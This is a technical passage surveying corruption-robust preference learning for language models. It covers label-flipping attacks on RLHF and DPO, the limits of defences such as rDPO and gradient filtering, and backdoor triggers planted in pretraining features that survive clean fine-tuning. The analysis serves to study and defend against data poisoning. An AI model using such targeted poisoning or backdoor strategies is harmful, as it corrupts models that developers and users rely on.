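Corrupted labels are easier to handle than corrupted text. Zhou, Wu and Orabona let the attacker inspect the data and flip any fraction ε of the labels, and found that ordinary logistic regression is already robust to this. Under uniform coverage, the corruption adds a parameter error of order

ε / (γξ)

where γ is at most 1/4 and shrinks exponentially as the possible rewards grow. They scale v to length at most 1, so ξ is at most 1/d. For 4,096 features and 1% contamination, the error bound is therefore at least 164, far too large to be useful.

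They also proved a bound without uniform coverage. It limits the typical error in the predicted reward difference, averaged over the comparisons in the dataset, to order

√ε/γ + √(d/n)/γ

The first term is only 0.4 at 1% contamination, regardless of the number of features. But converting it into a bound on the policy's lost reward multiplies it by √(d · κ), where d is the number of features and κ measures how much more the policy's responses vary than the dataset's in the worst direction. With 4,096 features and κ = 1, the 0.4 becomes about 26. In RLHF with a cautious reward estimate, κ depends only on the policy one wants to match, but in DPO it covers every policy the model could represent and is often much larger.

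### Why the dimension comes back

Robust mean estimation has an error that doesn't grow with the dimension d, but no method can guarantee this when learning a policy from recorded rewards. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in the worst case any method loses reward of order d · ε, even if the attacker can change only the rewards and the learner chooses how to collect the data. Zhou, Wu and Orabona argue that learning from preferences is at least as hard.

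Suppose there are 100 kinds of response, and the learner has to estimate a reward for each. At least one kind makes up no more than 1% of the data, so an attacker who controls 1% of the data can replace every record of that kind and make it look better than all the others. If the learner uses those records, it may choose a bad response. If it discards them and they were genuine, it may reject the best one. So no method can give a useful worst-case guarantee once the number of rewards to estimate, d, reaches about 1/ε, where ε is the fraction of data the attacker controls.

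A policy depends on many separate estimates, so an attacker can aim all of its poisoned examples at the estimate with the least data. The same strategy gains nothing against a robust mean, which is a single average over all the data.

Researchers have weakened the coverage assumption in exchange for a slower rate. Mandal and colleagues have versions whose error shrinks like ε^(1/4) or √ε, which require good coverage only of the responses that a good policy would give. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) obtained rates of nearly ε and of √ε for several agents with different preferences. But Zhang and colleagues also showed that without full coverage, a learner who doesn't know ε cannot in general adapt to it. Mean estimation has no such restriction, so the annotator records are more useful here.

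### Random flips and chosen flips

Most robust versions of DPO assume that annotators make random mistakes. One of the best known, rDPO, assumes that each label flips with a known probability ρ. If z is 1 when the first response won and 0 when it lost, the method in effect replaces z by

(z − ρ) / (1 − 2ρ)

With ρ = 10%, the labels 1 and 0 become 1.125 and −0.125. These corrected labels equal the true ones on average, so the error disappears as the dataset grows. For models linear in frozen features, Zhou, Wu and Orabona proved that the error falls like 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it.

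An attacker can instead reverse every label on one topic that makes up 10% of the data. The corrected labels on that topic then all point the wrong way, and more data of the same kind doesn't help. According to the bounds of Zhou, Wu and Orabona, the correction even multiplies the attacker's effect by 1/(1 − 2ρ), or 1.25 here. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the probability of a flip depend on the comparison, and proves that training on the flipped data with a corrected loss has the same optimum as training on clean data. This suits annotators who make more mistakes on hard questions, but it still assumes that flips follow the fitted model, and an attacker's flips needn't.

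Random flips also do little harm to begin with. If 90% of annotators prefer one response and 30% of labels then flip at random, that response still gets 66% of the labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained on HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, after random swaps of up to half the labels. With 10% swapped, the models' accuracy at picking the preferred response fell by only 0.9 percentage points. One model, DeBERTa, stayed above 61% accuracy with up to 30% swapped. The gap in reward between preferred and rejected responses was more sensitive, halving at 16% swapped labels for DeBERTa and 33% for the larger Gemma-2-2B. A developer who monitors only accuracy could therefore miss a lot of corruption.

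Some experiments flip labels at random even where the theory covers flips chosen by an attacker. Zhou, Wu and Orabona fine-tuned GPT2-large, a small language model, with 1,697 synthetic comparisons about financial choices. With about 38% of labels flipped at random, the rDPO model beat the model it was trained from in 65.8% of judgements, compared with 60.4% for ordinary DPO. The further 10% of "corrupted" labels they added were also chosen at random.

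### Experiments with an adversary

Yang and colleagues did test chosen flips. Their defence uses the fact that reversing a comparison changes its gradient from −(1 − p)v to pv, a difference of exactly v whatever the model's current weights are. The developer can therefore rank comparisons by the length of v before training and delete the K with the longest v, where K is the largest number of flips the developer wants to withstand. A softer version keeps those comparisons but gives them less weight, and neither version tries to identify which comparisons were poisoned.

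The researchers trained a linear policy on 384 frozen features and flipped 48,000 of the 160,000 labels. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each policy's choice probabilities and those of a policy trained on clean data, which is zero for identical policies. In the second row, all three methods also penalised distance from the starting weights.

| Attack | No comparisons deleted | Longest deleted | Longest given less weight |
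|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the comparisons with the longest v | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Steer towards a policy the attacker chose | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

The first attack is the best case for this defence, because the attacker flips the same comparisons that the developer deletes. Against the second, more realistic attack, deletion reduced the divergence by only 9%. Yang and colleagues call a 30% attack a severe stress test. They found that with fewer flips, the defences can do more harm than the attack.

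Their theorem covers every possible choice of K flips, but its bound divides the error in the gradient by the smallest curvature of the loss. If every v had length 1 and the differences spread evenly over the 384 directions, the bound on the divergence would exceed a million at this level of contamination. The measured values were all below 0.2, so the guarantee doesn't explain them.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) also used adversaries, with a learner that keeps collecting comparisons as it learns. Its method gives less weight to comparisons about which the learner is uncertain. Under four attacks, this method consistently lost less reward than a robust method without the weights. In the paper's bound, C flipped labels reduce total reward by at most order d · C, where d is the number of features, however long learning continues.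 The average harm per comparison therefore shrinks as honest feedback accumulates, but with thousands of features, each flip may reduce total reward by thousands of times the amount at stake in one comparison.

None of these experiments applies a gradient filter to a large chat model. Mandal and colleagues ran only preliminary simulations in a grid world. They describe fine-tuning language models on corrupted data as an interesting and challenging next step.

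### A backdoor in the features

The theorems compare the learned weights with the best weights for the given features, and assume the features themselves are sound. Suppose an attacker has poisoned pretraining so that any response containing a certain phrase gets the features of an excellent answer. If the developer then fits a reward model to clean comparisons, the contamination fraction is zero and the weights may be exactly right, but any response containing the phrase still gets a high reward.

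This danger is realistic. In Hu and colleagues' backdoored agents, a backdoor from pretraining survived clean fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, even though the developer could still change the model. Freezing the features makes the loss convex by excluding from training the part of the model where an earlier attacker may have left a backdoor, so later training cannot repair it.

### Low-rank adapters

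Developers who want more flexibility than a linear model often train low-rank adapters. They freeze a layer's weight matrix W and add the product of two thin matrices:

W_new = W + B · A

For a layer with 5,120 inputs and 5,120 outputs, the rank-8 adapter matrices B and A together have about 82,000 entries, compared with 26 million in the weight matrix W. Adapting four such weight matrices in each of 40 layers takes about 13 million parameters. With d = 13 million parameters and a contaminated fraction ε of 1%, a requirement of order d/ε is about 1.3 billion examples, or about 8,000 times the 160,000 comparisons that Yang and colleagues used. A low effective dimension might reduce the number of examples needed to estimate one average gradient.

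The product also makes the loss non-convex. If A and B are single numbers, fitting their product to 1 gives the loss (ab − 1)², the earlier example in which Sever could stop at a bad solution. Doubling B and halving A leaves the model unchanged, so the data can't determine the parameters, and guarantees about parameter error no longer apply. Robust methods for recovering a low-rank matrix don't apply directly either, because they assume measurements that are linear in the matrix, but an adapter's effect passes through all the later layers before reaching the output.

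*SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers a guarantee that allows non-linear policies. It replaces the usual logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, so a false label can't produce an arbitrarily large loss. If a model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.1%, the logarithmic loss is 6.9 and the squared loss is just under 1. But the theorem assumes that training finds the best policy in the class, which nobody can guarantee for a large network. It also uses Huber's model for labels, in which chance determines which labels are corrupt. The attacker decides what happens to those labels but can't concentrate them on one topic. Mandal and colleagues use a trimmed-likelihood approach, and Nika and colleagues know of no robust version of it that goes beyond generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression.

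### Rare triggers in preference data

In a preference comparison, a backdoor trigger in the prompt is present for both responses, so a feature that records only its presence cancels out of v. A linear reward model can learn the backdoor only if some frozen feature responds to the combination of the trigger and a particular kind of response. Features from a large language model may well do this, because the model reads the prompt and response together.

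Suppose only one in a million clean comparisons differs along such a direction, and by a length of 1. Uniform coverage then holds only with ξ at or below 0.000001, so ε/ξ is at least 10,000 at 1% contamination. These rare comparisons contribute almost nothing to clean risk. The coverage assumption would rule out this weakness, but a dataset satisfies it only if it already contains many honestly labeled comparisons with the trigger.

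An attacker who can only flip labels is more limited, because they must use a phrase that already occurs in the prompts. The users in Hillel and colleagues' experiments were not limited in this way, since they wrote prompts as well as voting on the answers. The lower bound also indicates how much honest data a developer would need. If attackers may control 1% of the comparisons, the comparisons that test a particular trigger must make up more than 1% of the dataset, or the attackers could replace all of them.
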